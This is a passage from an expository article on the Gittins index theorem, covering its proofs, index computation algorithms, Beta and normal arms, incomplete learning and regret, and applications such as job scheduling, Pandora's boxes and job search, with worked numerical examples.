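Gittins and Jones originally proved the theorem by an interchange argument, which explains why the index is a ratio. Suppose a player can play arm 1 until a stopping time τ and arm 2 until a stopping time σ, in either order. Let R_1 and R_2 be the expected discounted rewards of these blocks and D_1 and D_2 their expected discounted times. Starting with arm 1 is worth R_1 + E[β^τ] R_2, and starting with arm 2 is worth R_2 + E[β^σ] R_1. Since D_1 = (1 − E[β^τ])/(1 − β), and likewise for D_2, starting with arm 1 is better exactly when R_1/D_1 is larger than R_2/D_2. But a policy may also switch back and forth between arms depending on the results, so the proof has to show that moving the best arm's plays to the front never lowers the expected discounted reward.

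Whittle's 1980 proof adds a formula for the value of the whole problem. In it, the player may retire at any time for a single payment M. For one arm, the optimal value rises with M, and the slope is the expected discount factor at retirement. Whittle's insight was that the slope for the whole family is the product of the slopes for the separate arms, which one can check with the dynamic programming equation. Scully and Terenin explain this product by treating discounting as a chance that the problem ends at each step. They define an arm's surrogate value as the lowest index it would reach if the player advanced it until the end. The slope for an arm is the probability that its surrogate value is at most M. Because the arms are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability that all the surrogate values are at most M. The value of the family is then the expected value of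 the highest surrogate value.

For the boxes from the start, we can now find the value of the best policy without comparing any policies. In Scully and Terenin's version, an open box has its prize as its index, and the two closed boxes have indices of 12 and 13. Box 1 has a surrogate value of 12 if it contains 14, and 0 if it is empty. Box 2 has a surrogate value of 13 with probability 1/5, and otherwise 0. The open box always has a surrogate value of 10. The highest of the three is 13 with probability 0.2, 12 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.4, so its average is 11.4, which is the value of the best policy.

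The proof by Bertsimas and Niño-Mora (1993), in *Conservation Laws, Extended Polymatroids and Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, uses linear programming, the theory of maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. It describes each policy by the expected discounted number of times the policy advances an arm from each state. The total reward is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the reward for its state. Under every policy, the numbers add up to 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.9. For any group of states, a weighted sum of their numbers has a minimum, which a policy reaches by advancing arms from those states only when no arm is in any other state. These constraints define a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to the policies that rank all the states in a fixed order. The total reward, like any weighted sum of the numbers, reaches its maximum at a corner, so some fixed ranking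 of the states is optimal.

This proof shows separately that a fixed ranking of all the states is optimal and that each state's place in the ranking comes from a number that depends only on its own arm. The weight for a state in the constraints is the expected discounted number of plays, starting with the present one, until the arm is back in the chosen group of states. An arm moves only among its own states, so neither this weight nor the index depends on the other arms. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora show that in a queue where customers may rejoin as a different type after being served, ranking the types is still optimal, even though a type's index can depend on all the other types. Their method also shows how far the rewards can change before the best ranking changes.

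The argument assumes finitely many states, as does the elementary proof in Tsitsiklis's *A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem* (1994). Proofs of this kind show that the state with the highest index should always come first, merge it into the others and repeat the argument with one state fewer. Arms whose states are beliefs usually have infinitely many states. Russo suggests approximating them, as closely as one likes, with arms that have a very large but finite number of states. Weber's and Whittle's arguments don't require finitely many states, so they cover an untried drug directly.

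## How are the indices computed, and how does the resulting policy behave?

For an arm with finitely many states, we can compute the indices one at a time, from highest to lowest. It is best to continue only while the index stays above its starting value, so the states already ranked determine the stopping rule for the next one.

Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc turned this into the largest-remaining-index algorithm in 1985. Chakravorty and Mahajan work through it for their four-state arm, with β = 0.75:

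| From state | Reward | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

1. State 3 has the highest reward. No average can exceed the highest reward, so its index is 30.
2. From each other state, we play once and continue only while the arm is in state 3. Starting in state 1, the expected discounted reward is 16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30 = 34 and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the ratio is 21.25. The ratio is 19.77 for state 2 and 4 for state 4. State 1 comes next, with an index of 21.25.
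3. Now we continue in states 1 and 3. The arm can move back and forth between them, so the totals come from linear equations. Let D_x be the expected discounted reward from state x until the arm leaves the two states. Then D_1 = 16 + 0.75 × (0.1 D_1 + 0.8 D_3) and D_3 = 30 + 0.75 × 0.2 D_1, which gives D_1 = 40.72 and D_3 = 36.11. From state 2 the total is 19 + 0.75 × (0.5 × 40.72 + 0.1 × 36.11) = 36.98. The same equations with every reward set to 1 give a time of 1.815. The ratio for state 2 is 20.37, and for state 4 it is still 4.
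4. Only state 4 remains. Continuing in the other three states gives 30.37/2.295 = 13.24.

Taking the largest ratio at each step picks the correct next state in the ranking, because that state's ratio is exact and the others may be too low but never too high. The other ratios come from a stopping rule that may not be the best one for those states. State 1 ranks above state 2 despite its smaller reward because it usually leads directly to state 3.

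### The cost of larger arms

Step k requires solving two systems of about k equations each, so computing the indices of an arm with m states takes roughly m⁴/3 arithmetic operations. Sonin's state-elimination algorithm needs only 2m³/3, as do methods by Denardo, Park and Rothblum and by Niño-Mora. For 1,000 states, these methods take about 667 million operations instead of 333 billion.

Sonin's algorithm saves work by removing each state once it has an index. After state 3 is removed, the arm passes through it without stopping. State 1 then leads to state 2 with weight 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36, where the 0.75 accounts for the extra step, and the reward from state 1 becomes 34. The algorithm repeats its search for the highest ratio on the remaining three-state arm.

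Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, gave the first method whose running time grows more slowly than m³. At each step it corrects the previous solution instead of solving new equations, and it occasionally uses fast matrix multiplication to bring everything up to date. Its running time is proportional to m^2.5286, where the exponent depends on the fastest matrix multiplication known at the time. The program takes less than a second for 1,000 states and less than ten minutes for 15,000. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) still calls the subcubic approach the state of the art.

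A player who only needs the index of the current state can use a method by Katehakis and Veinott. It uses a game in which the player may, at every step, carry on or jump back to the starting state. The index is 1 − β times the best discounted total in this game, because the player can repeat the most rewarding stretch forever. For state 2 the total is 81.49, so the index is 81.49 × 0.25 = 20.37.

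### Beta arms

An arm with an unknown success probability has infinitely many states, so no algorithm can rank them all. The usual method compares the arm with one whose payoff is known, as Bellman did, and stops the calculation after N pulls. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) describes this method and provides free software.

Fix a charge λ for each pull, and let W(a, b) be the best expected profit from state (a, b) when the player may stop at any time. With m = a/(a + b),

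W(a, b) = max{0, m − λ + β [m W(a + 1, b) + (1 − m) W(a, b + 1)]}.

1. Choose an interval that contains the index, and set λ to its midpoint.
2. After N pulls, assume that the player learns nothing more. The profit from there on is (m − λ)/(1 − β) if m is above λ, and otherwise 0.
3. Work backward to the present state with the equation for W.
4. If the profit is positive, the index is above λ, so keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
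5. Repeat until the interval is short enough. Starting from a width of 1, it takes 14 rounds to get below 0.0001.

For an untried arm at β = 0.9, the case N = 1 can be done by hand. The player stops after a failure, which lowers the mean to 1/3, and continues forever after a success, which raises it to 2/3. The break-even charge λ therefore solves 0.5 − λ + 9 × 0.5 × (2/3 − λ) = 0, which gives λ = 0.636. The result is 0.681 for N = 2 and 0.695 for N = 3. All three values are below the true index of 0.703 because ending the learning early removes some of the player's options.

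We can also get an upper limit on the index by assuming that the first pull reveals the success probability exactly. The break-even charge λ then satisfies λ = 0.5 + 0.9 × λ²/2, which gives λ ≈ 0.760. Edwards uses upper and lower limits like these to choose the first interval.

In Edwards's tests with an untried arm, a cutoff of N = 100 gave the index to five decimal places at β = 0.9. At β = 0.99, reducing the error to 0.00001 required N = 800, because rewards far in the future still matter. Computing the indices of 5,151 states to within 0.0001 took just over four minutes on one processor. The table has to be computed only once for each discount factor, and every Beta arm can use it.

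Small errors in the computed indices do little harm, because the policy picks the wrong arm only when two indices are nearly equal, and then the wrong arm is almost as good. Katehakis and Veinott proved that if every index is accurate to within ε, the policy's performance is within ε of the best possible.

### The table for β = 0.9

Weber's table gives these indices for an arm in state Beta(a, b):

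| b \ a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7029 | 0.8001 | 0.8452 | 0.8723 | 0.8905 | 0.9039 | 0.9141 |
| 2 | 0.5001 | 0.6346 | 0.7072 | 0.7539 | 0.7869 | 0.8115 | 0.8307 |
| 3 | 0.3796 | 0.5163 | 0.6010 | 0.6579 | 0.6996 | 0.7318 | 0.7573 |
| 4 | 0.3021 | 0.4342 | 0.5184 | 0.5809 | 0.6276 | 0.6642 | 0.6940 |
| 5 | 0.2488 | 0.3720 | 0.4561 | 0.5179 | 0.5676 | 0.6071 | 0.6395 |
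| 6 | 0.2103 | 0.3245 | 0.4058 | 0.4677 | 0.5168 | 0.5581 | 0.5923 |
| 7 | 0.1815 | 0.2871 | 0.3647 | 0.4257 | 0.4748 | 0.5156 | 0.5510 |
| 8 | 0.1591 | 0.2569 | 0.3308 | 0.3900 | 0.4387 | 0.4795 | 0.5144 |

Weber's slides mix two labellings. They compare the entries for Beta(2, 3) and Beta(6, 7), 0.5163 and 0.5156, but the means printed next to them, 3/7 and 7/15, belong to Beta(3, 4) and Beta(7, 8), which are the states of the two drugs from the start. The means of Beta(2, 3) and Beta(6, 7) are 0.40 and 0.46. The less familiar drug has the higher index under either labelling, so the conclusion is the same.

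Along the diagonal, where the mean is always 0.5, the learning component shrinks from 0.203 for Beta(1, 1) to 0.051 for Beta(7, 7).

A success always raises an arm's index and a failure always lowers it. The policy therefore never leaves an arm right after a success.

The index also rises with β, and unfamiliar arms gain the most. At β = 0.9, a drug with two cures and one failure (0.707) ranks just above an untried one (0.703). At β = 0.99, according to the table in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, the untried drug has an index of 0.870, and a drug with one failure needs four cures to beat it. Kelly proved that as β approaches 1, the policy approaches the rule of pulling the arm with the fewest failures and breaking ties in favor of the one with the most successes.

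### Normal arms

Two numbers describe the belief about a normal arm, its mean m and variance v, and both can take any value. The noise variance σ² is a third number. Fortunately, adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the index, and measuring rewards in different units multiplies the index by the conversion factor. Yao states the two facts as one equation, which gives

G(m, v, σ²) = m + σ × G(0, v/σ², 1).

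Only β and the ratio v/σ² still matter, so each β needs a single-column table. A convenient label for its entries is n = σ²/v, which works like a number of past observations.

For example, suppose the belief is N(5, 1.6) and the noise variance is 16, so n = 10. The entry for n = 10 is 0.131 at β = 0.9, so the index is 5 + 4 × 0.131 = 5.52. At β = 0.99 the entry is 0.353 and the index is 6.41.

Edwards computes the entries with the method for Beta arms, using a fine grid of possible means. The grid can leave out every mean below the starting one. An arm with a lower mean and more observations always has a lower index than at the start, so the player would stop there. Computing an entry to three-decimal accuracy takes 12 seconds for β up to 0.99.

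*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) applies the same idea to testing large language models when each test costs money and the number of tests is limited. An arm's index is its current mean minus a number that depends only on how many tests the arm has had. The program computes these numbers in advance, and arms with the same cost, prior variance, noise and horizon share one table. Each choice among K arms then takes only K lookups.

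### Approximate formulas

When β is close to 1, a formula can replace the long calculation. The usual approach treats the posterior mean as if it moved continuously (as Brownian motion) rather than in jumps. The index is then approximately

m + σ√c × b(s), where c = −ln β and s = v/(cσ²).

The function b is the same for all normal arms, but it has no exact formula. Brezzi and Lai fitted one in five pieces. Chick and Gans (2009), in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, fitted another, which for s between 1/7 and 100 is

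b(s) ≈ exp(−0.02645 (ln s)² + 0.89106 ln s − 0.4873).

For smaller s, it is s/√2.

Continuous movement lets the player stop at any instant, which makes the index too high. Yao's correction subtracts 0.583 × σw/√(1 + w), where w = v/σ². Yao also suggests using s/√2 for b throughout, which gives a short formula. The table compares the approximations with Gittins's numerical values for an arm with m = 0 and σ = 1.

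| β | n | Numerical value | Brezzi and Lai | Yao's short formula | Chick and Gans, with Yao's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0218 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.353 | 0.185 | 0.650 | 0.359 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0549 | 0.0380 | 0.0647 | 0.0555 |

The combination in the last column is within 3% in all four cases. Yao's short formula is accurate only when s is small, as in the second row.

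Brezzi and Lai's formula also covers Beta arms, with m and v set to the mean and variance of the Beta distribution and σ² set to m(1 − m). Chakravorty and Mahajan recommend it when β is above 0.8 and a and b are both above 4. Outside that range, it can change which arm is chosen. At β = 0.9 it gives 0.509 for Beta(6, 7), close to the true 0.516, but only 0.485 for Beta(2, 3), so a doctor who relied on it would choose the wrong drug in Weber's example.

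Some arms have no convenient formula for their transition probabilities, for instance because the prior isn't conjugate. For these arms, the method of Baas and colleagues needs only a program that can simulate future rewards. It limits the number of steps and the size of the rewards, estimates the best profit at a given charge, and adjusts the charge until that profit is zero.

The method estimates the best profit by starting from the profit of a player who can see the whole future, which is easy to simulate but too high, and then subtracting a series of corrections. After K terms, the error is at most the range of possible profits divided by K + 1. Each correction requires simulations inside simulations, so high accuracy takes a lot of computation, but the result comes with a confidence interval.

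Sometimes there is no simulator, only past data. *Scheduling jobs with unknown size distribution in a M/G/1 queue* (2026) estimates the index from a sample of job sizes. It proves that the estimate is close to the true index when the sample is large, if the sizes are bounded and their density is smooth and never close to zero.

### Giving up on the better arm

Suppose a doctor can choose between an untried drug, with a uniform belief about its cure rate, and an old drug known to cure 60% of patients, with β = 0.9. The untried drug has an index of 0.703, so the doctor tries it first. If it doesn't cure the first patient, its index falls to 0.5001, and the doctor switches to the old drug for good.

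If the new drug cures 90% of patients, it fails on the first patient one time in ten, and the doctor abandons it. Later bad runs, such as a cure followed by two failures, can also lead the doctor to abandon it. Altogether, the doctor gives up on a drug much better than the old one about 11.5% of the time.

This policy is optimal because the doctor doesn't know that the drug's true cure rate is 90%. Imagine 10,000 untried drugs whose cure rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. About 5,000 fail with the first patient. Of these, 4,200 have cure rates below 60%, and only 50 have rates of 90% or more. By dropping all 5,000, the doctor loses those 50 but avoids many more bad drugs.

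After the failure, trying the drug once more isn't worthwhile, even if the try revealed its exact cure rate. The expected cure rate is now 1/3, so the try loses 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 expected cures. If the doctor knew the exact rate, they would keep the drug only if that rate was above 0.6, and the average gain per later patient would be 0.0213 cures. The later patients have a total weight of 9, so the total gain is 0.192 cures, which is less than the loss. Before the first patient, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.1 cures and a gain of 0.72.

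A more patient doctor gives up on the drug later. At β = 0.99 the index is 0.7005 after one failure and 0.567 after two, so the doctor would try the drug on a second patient. The chance of abandoning the 90% drug is then a little over 1%.

The same thing happens when both drugs are uncertain. The index of a drug in constant use approaches its true cure rate. Suppose β = 0.9 and drug A, which has a true rate of 0.9, fails on its first use. Its index stays at 0.5001 until the doctor uses it again. If drug B has a true rate of 0.8, its index settles near 0.8, and the doctor never returns to A unless B has a bad run early on.

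Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, found it in a model of a shop that tries two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop may settle on the worse price forever, even though it experiments optimally. Chakravorty and Mahajan report Brezzi and Lai's (2000) general result that the index policy eventually settles on one arm, and that with positive probability this arm isn't the best.

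Incomplete learning is a problem when a trial is also meant to show which treatment is better. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* simulated a trial with 148 patients and two treatments that cure 30% and 50%. Under equal randomization, half the patients got the better treatment, 59 were cured on average, and the trial detected the difference 81% of the time. Under the index policy, 86% got the better treatment and 70 were cured, but the trial detected the difference only 36% of the time.

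The index policy also underestimated the worse treatment, whose observed cure rate averaged 23% instead of 30%, because the policy abandons a treatment after bad luck and then collects no more data to correct the estimate. Adding to each index a random bonus that shrinks as data on that treatment accumulate restored the detection rate to 79%, and the policy still cured 65 patients.

### Regret as a different aim

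Many researchers judge policies by regret instead. Regret is the expected reward from always pulling the best arm minus the expected reward from the policy. All pulls count equally, and the policy must do well for every set of success probabilities, not just on average over a prior.

If a policy can abandon the best arm forever, its regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls T. In the example with the 60% drug, it loses an average of about 0.115 × 0.3 = 0.035 cures per patient, or roughly 350 cures over 10,000 patients. Regret can grow much more slowly than this. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that if a policy's regret grows slowly for all possible success probabilities, it must still grow at least in proportion to ln T, and they found policies that achieve the minimum. With two unknown arms that succeed 90% and 60% of the time, the minimum is about 0.96 × ln T, or roughly 9 lost successes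 in 10,000 pulls.

Such policies keep returning to every arm, though more and more rarely. With a fixed discount factor, that isn't worthwhile. Each check gives up about the same immediate reward whenever it happens, but its benefit is limited because all later rewards together have a weight of only β/(1 − β).

Farias and Gutin (2022) proved in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* that for any fixed discount factor there are problems where the index policy's regret grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, they raise the discount factor over time, using 1 − 1/t at step t. Since a discount factor of β corresponds to an average of 1/(1 − β) remaining steps, the player at step t plans about t steps ahead.

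The abandoned drug's index rises with the discount factor, even if nobody uses the drug. After one failure the index is 0.5001 at step 10, when the factor is 0.9. If the drug were still unused by step 100, when the factor is 0.99, its index would be 0.7005. That is above the old drug's 0.6, so the doctor must have tried the abandoned drug again by then.

To avoid computing a new table at every step, Farias and Gutin replace the index with an upper bound. They compute the bound as if the player looked only K pulls ahead and the Kth pull revealed the arm's true mean. With K = 1, this is the simplification that gave 0.760 for an untried arm at β = 0.9. The bound falls toward the Gittins index as K grows.

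They proved that this policy achieves the Lai–Robbins minimum for Beta arms at every fixed K, and conjectured that the exact Gittins index with the same rising discount factor does too. In their simulations, even K = 1 had lower regret than Thompson sampling and the other leading methods they tested.

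## Which scheduling and search problems have the same form?

The main examples so far have been arms with an unknown success probability or mean, where the state is a belief about that value. The model also covers problems with nothing to estimate, because it requires only a known state that changes when someone advances the process. For example, the state can be how much of a task is done or whether a box has been opened.

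### Jobs on one machine

Suppose several jobs wait for one machine. A job needs t steps of work and pays a reward r on the last of them. It is a bandit process:

- The state is the number of steps still to do, starting at t.
- Advancing the job lowers this number by one with certainty. A finished job stays at 0.
- The reward is r for the step that finishes the job and 0 for every other step.

Stopping before the job is finished earns nothing, and continuing afterward only adds time, so it is best to stop after exactly t steps. The discounted reward is then r β^(t−1) and the discounted time is 1 + β + … + β^(t−1), so the index is

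G = r β^(t−1) (1 − β)/(1 − β^t).

Weber gives the example of one job that yields a reward of 9 on its fifth step and another that yields 6 on its second. At β = 0.9 their indices are 5.905/4.095 = 1.44 and 5.4/1.9 = 2.84, so the machine should do the short job first. The 6 then arrives on the second step and the 9 on the seventh, for a total discounted reward of 10.18. The opposite order gives 9.09. The greedy policy ranks the two jobs equally at the start, since both yield 0 on their first step.

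Weber's formula has β^t instead of β^(t−1) because he dates each reward one step later. This multiplies every index by β, giving 1.30 and 2.56, but doesn't change the order of the jobs.

The machine may switch jobs before finishing one, but doing so never improves the schedule. As work on the five-step job proceeds, its index rises from 1.44 to 1.91, 2.69, 4.26 and finally 9. The indices of the other jobs don't change while they wait, so a job that has the highest index when it starts keeps it until it finishes.

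Weber also derives the ranking without the index theorem, by swapping two neighboring jobs in a schedule. The swap doesn't change when the rewards from the other jobs arrive, so only the rewards from the pair need comparing. This is the same comparison as the one between two blocks of plays in Gittins and Jones's proof, and it shows that the job with the higher index should go first.

As β approaches 1, the index approaches r/t, the reward per step of work. Heavier discounting favors short jobs. A one-step job with a reward of 1.7 has an index of 1.7 at any β. It goes before the five-step job at β = 0.9, but at β = 0.99 the five-step job has an index of 1.76 and goes first.

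### Pandora's boxes

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied a searcher called Pandora who faces several closed boxes. Each box contains a prize drawn independently from its own known distribution, and Pandora pays a known fee to open it. She may open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but keeps only the best prize found. The same model describes a search for a house, a supplier or a cheaper way to make a product.

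At first sight this problem doesn't fit the model. Taking a prize ends the search, whereas a simple family goes on forever and has no separate option to stop. The solution is to turn an opened box into a sure arm. A prize of x becomes a payment of (1 − β)x at every step, which adds up to x over an endless future. Each box is then a bandit process:

- A closed box has reward −c, where c is the opening fee. Its next state is the prize x, drawn from the box's distribution.
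- An open box with prize x has reward (1 − β)x and stays in the same state.

A sure arm that is the best choice now remains the best choice, so playing it forever is the same as stopping and taking the prize. Pandora also can't gain by keeping two prizes and switching between them, because she could play the larger one at every step where she plays the smaller one.

To find the index of a closed box, imagine an open box beside it with a prize of z. Taking the open prize is worth z. Opening the closed box first and then taking the better of the two is worth −c + β E[max(x, z)]. Pandora is indifferent when

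z = −c + β E[max(x, z)].

Weitzman calls this z the reservation price of the box. The corresponding payment per step, (1 − β)z, is the Gittins index. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop as soon as the best prize found exceeds the reservation prices of all the closed boxes. The lecture slides *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) describe the reservation price as a sufficient statistic for an alternative's value, so there is no need to compare durations, costs and distributions separately.

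Without discounting, the equation says that the fee equals the expected gain over z, or E[max(x − z, 0)] = c. For the two boxes of Scully and Terenin, each with a fee of 1, this gives:

- Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, so (14 − z)/2 = 1 and z = 12.
- Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, so (18 − z)/5 = 1 and z = 13.

Both numbers exceed the open prize of 10, and box 2 has the higher one, so Pandora opens box 2 first. If it contains 18, she stops. If it is empty, she opens box 1, because its number, 12, is above 10. This order earns the average given earlier, −1 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × (−1 + 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10) = 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1.

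The difference of 0.1 is small, but Scully and Terenin point out that in other examples the loss from looking only one box ahead can be arbitrarily large.

Weitzman gives a general formula for boxes that contain either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing. Without discounting, it reduces to z = R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening the box. If every box might hold the same object, R is the same for all, and the searcher should look first where the chance of success per dollar, p/c, is highest. This was already a familiar rule for finding lost objects.

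### Why the worse-looking project can come first

Weitzman's main example is a company that wants a cheaper production process. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period, so β = 1/1.1.

| | Alpha | Omega |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
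| Value if it were the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and has higher expected savings. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Alpha's savings will still be available if omega fails, and alpha is unnecessary if omega succeeds.

The reservation price depends only on outcomes above it, since the searcher would never use a lower one. If alpha's lower outcome were 0 instead of 55, its value as the only project would fall from 55.5 to 30.5, but its reservation price would stay at 55.8. Spreading out the good outcomes raises the reservation price, so Weitzman recommends looking early at projects with a small chance of a large payoff.

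Omega takes two periods, so its bandit process needs one more state. The company pays 20 on the first step, waits on the second and then learns the result, so β² replaces β in the equation for z. In the bandit version the company could interrupt the wait to work on alpha, but it has no reason to, because omega's index is higher after the company has paid the cost than it was at the start.

Weitzman proved the rule by showing that if Pandora starts with any other box, a particular change to her plan improves it. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Kleinberg and two co-authors found a new interpretation almost forty years later. They replace each box with a free one containing the smaller of its prize and its reservation price, which is the surrogate value described earlier.

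The rule assumes that Pandora must open a box before taking its prize. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the search order and the stopping rule can change when she may take a box unopened.

### Research in stages and drilling for oil

Weitzman listed several features of real research that the boxes leave out, including the option to pay for a project in installments and back out if it starts to look bad. Weitzman thought this option very hard to model well. A bandit process can include it, because an arm may have any number of states between "closed" and "open". Scully and Terenin work out the two-stage case, where a first inspection reveals a label and a second reveals the prize.

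For example, a pharmaceutical company may need one drug for a disease. A laboratory test of a compound costs 2, and 30% of compounds pass. A clinical trial then costs 10, and half of the compounds that passed the test succeed. The drug is worth 100, and we ignore discounting.

1. After the laboratory test, the compound is an ordinary box with R = 100, c = 10 and p = 0.5, so its reservation price is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80.
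2. Before the test, the fee of 2 must equal the expected gain over z. With probability 0.3 the company goes on to the trial, which is worth −10 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × z, or 40 − 0.5z more than z. So 0.3 × (40 − 0.5z) = 2, and z = 66.7.

If the company had to pay for both stages in advance, the cost would be 12, the chance of success 0.15, and the reservation price only 20. The option to back out raises the reservation price by 46.7.

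The calculation changes if the company can sell every drug that works. Drugs no longer compete to be the one the company keeps, only for its time. Each project then resembles a job that may fail. Its reward is −2 for the laboratory test and −10 + 0.5 × 100 = 40 for the trial, and afterward it pays 0 (the value of the drug is part of the trial's reward). At β = 0.9 the index of an untested compound is

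(−2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 40)/(1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 6.93.

If another project needs one more step and has an expected profit of 6, its index is 6. The company should therefore start with the untested compound, even though its first step loses money. This order is worth 14.04, compared with 13.92 for the other order.

Gittins and Jones began with a planning problem of this kind. The model's weak point is its assumption that exactly one project advances at each step, since a large company runs many trials at once.

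Oil exploration also shows the difference between keeping one prize and keeping them all. Suppose it costs 10 to drill at either of two sites. Site A has a 50% chance of a field worth 100, and site B has a 20% chance of a field worth 180. For a company that can afford to develop only one field, the sites are two boxes with reservation prices of 80 and 130. Ignoring discounting, its expected profit is 58 if it starts at B and 56 if it starts at A, so it should drill at B first. A company that can develop every field it finds expects a profit of 40 from A and 26 from B. Each site pays only once, so these profits are also the indices, and with any discounting the company should drill at A first.

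Drilling sites often violate the independence condition, because neighboring sites share geology and a dry well at one makes a find at the next less likely. In a 2013 study of a North Sea oil and gas field, David Brown and James Smith handled this by grouping the sites into clusters and treating the clusters as independent.

### Choosing a job

In the simplest model of job search, all offers come from one distribution and each costs the same amount to find, which is equivalent to having infinitely many identical boxes. Weitzman notes that z is then also the value of searching optimally, so the searcher accepts the first offer worth at least z. Suppose the lifetime value of a job offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each offer costs 2 to find. Without discounting, the searcher should accept any offer above 80. At β = 0.95 the threshold falls to 66.5, because discounting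 makes later offers worth less.

Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index Excerpt*, applies the model of boxes with different distributions to occupations and college majors. Opening a box reveals its contents at once, but people usually learn whether a job suits them by doing it. Robert Miller's 1984 model of job matching and occupational choice therefore treats each job as an arm with an unknown quality of match. The worker's pay or output is a noisy signal of the match, and the belief about the match is normally distributed, as with the normal arms described earlier.

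Suppose a worker chooses between a job with a known monthly income and a new job with an uncertain one. The new job's monthly income varies around its true average with a standard deviation of $400. The worker's initial belief about that average carries as much weight as ten months of experience, and β is 0.99 per month. The table for normal arms gives a learning component of 0.353 × $400, or $141, for the new job's index. The worker should therefore take the new job even if its expected income is up to $141 a month lower.

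After ninety months in the job, the learning component is only $22, so the worker should leave if their estimate of the average income is more than $22 below the known income. Leaving this late is uncommon, because one month's income typically moves the estimate by $38 at the start but only $4 after ninety months.

Under the index, jobs with more to learn about are therefore attractive to inexperienced workers, who can leave if the match is bad. Miller used this to explain why young workers try risky occupations first.

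### Problems that end instead of discounting

Several of the examples had no discounting, although the model requires β to be below 1. One way to connect them is to let β approach 1. For Scully and Terenin's boxes, with one step per opening, the reservation prices are:

| β | Box 1 | Box 2 | Best first move beside an open prize of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9.64 | 8.00 | Take the open prize |
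| 0.99 | 11.74 | 12.33 | Open box 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | Open box 2 |

The payments per step, (1 − β)z, shrink to zero as β approaches 1, but the reservation prices z have sensible limits. Undiscounted problems therefore use z as the index.

The other connection is the constant chance of ending that discounting stands for. An undiscounted search also ends, but the player's actions determine when.

Weber presents both cases as golf with several balls, a problem that Dumitriu, Tetali and Winkler solved in 2003. At each turn the golfer chooses a ball and hits it, which incurs a cost and moves that ball at random. The game ends when any ball drops into the hole, and the golfer wants to minimize the expected total cost. A ball's index is the smallest prize for sinking it that would persuade the golfer to hit it at least once more. The golfer should always hit the ball with the smallest index.

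If every stroke has the same chance 1 − β of sinking the ball, the expected cost of the game equals the discounted cost of an ordinary bandit problem. Pandora's problem can also be written as a game of golf. The first stroke on a ball costs c and moves it to a position x, and the second costs −x and sinks it.

The discounted model is a special case in which every stroke has the same probability of ending the game. Scully and Terenin state one theorem for both versions, under the name "Markov chain selection". Each process must either have bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, or be certain to reach a final state, with a finite expected sum of absolute rewards on the way.

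The chance that the process ends can also differ between arms. In Weitzman's example, a gold-mining machine can work several mines, one after another. Mine i contains G_i of gold, and digging it out permanently breaks the machine with probability q_i. The index is G_i/q_i. If one mine has 10 units of gold and a 20% risk, and another has 30 units and a 50% risk, their indices are 50 and 60, so the riskier mine comes first. This order gives an expected total of 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 units, compared with 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 for the reverse order.

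Job scheduling can also be modeled without discounting. In Scully and Terenin's version, every step of work has a reward of −1, and the aim is to finish jobs early. The index of a job of known length is minus the number of steps left, so the job with the fewest steps left goes first. If the length is unknown, the state is the number of steps already worked. The index is then minus the lowest ratio of expected working time to the probability of finishing, over all deadlines for giving up.

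For example, job A is equally likely to take one step or ten, and job B always takes four. The ratio of expected steps to the probability of finishing is 2 if the machine gives up on A after one step, and 5.5 if it works on A to the end. A's index is therefore −2 and B's is −4, so A goes first. If A isn't finished after one step, it has nine steps left and an index of −9, and the machine should switch to B.

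The sum of the two finishing times is 12.5 on average under this policy. It is 13.5 if B goes first and 15 if the machine starts with A and never interrupts it. Scully and Terenin prove that the index policy minimizes the expected time of the first completion, the second completion and so on, so it also minimizes their expected sum. This result assumes that no new jobs arrive, so queues need a further argument.

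### Which language models to test further

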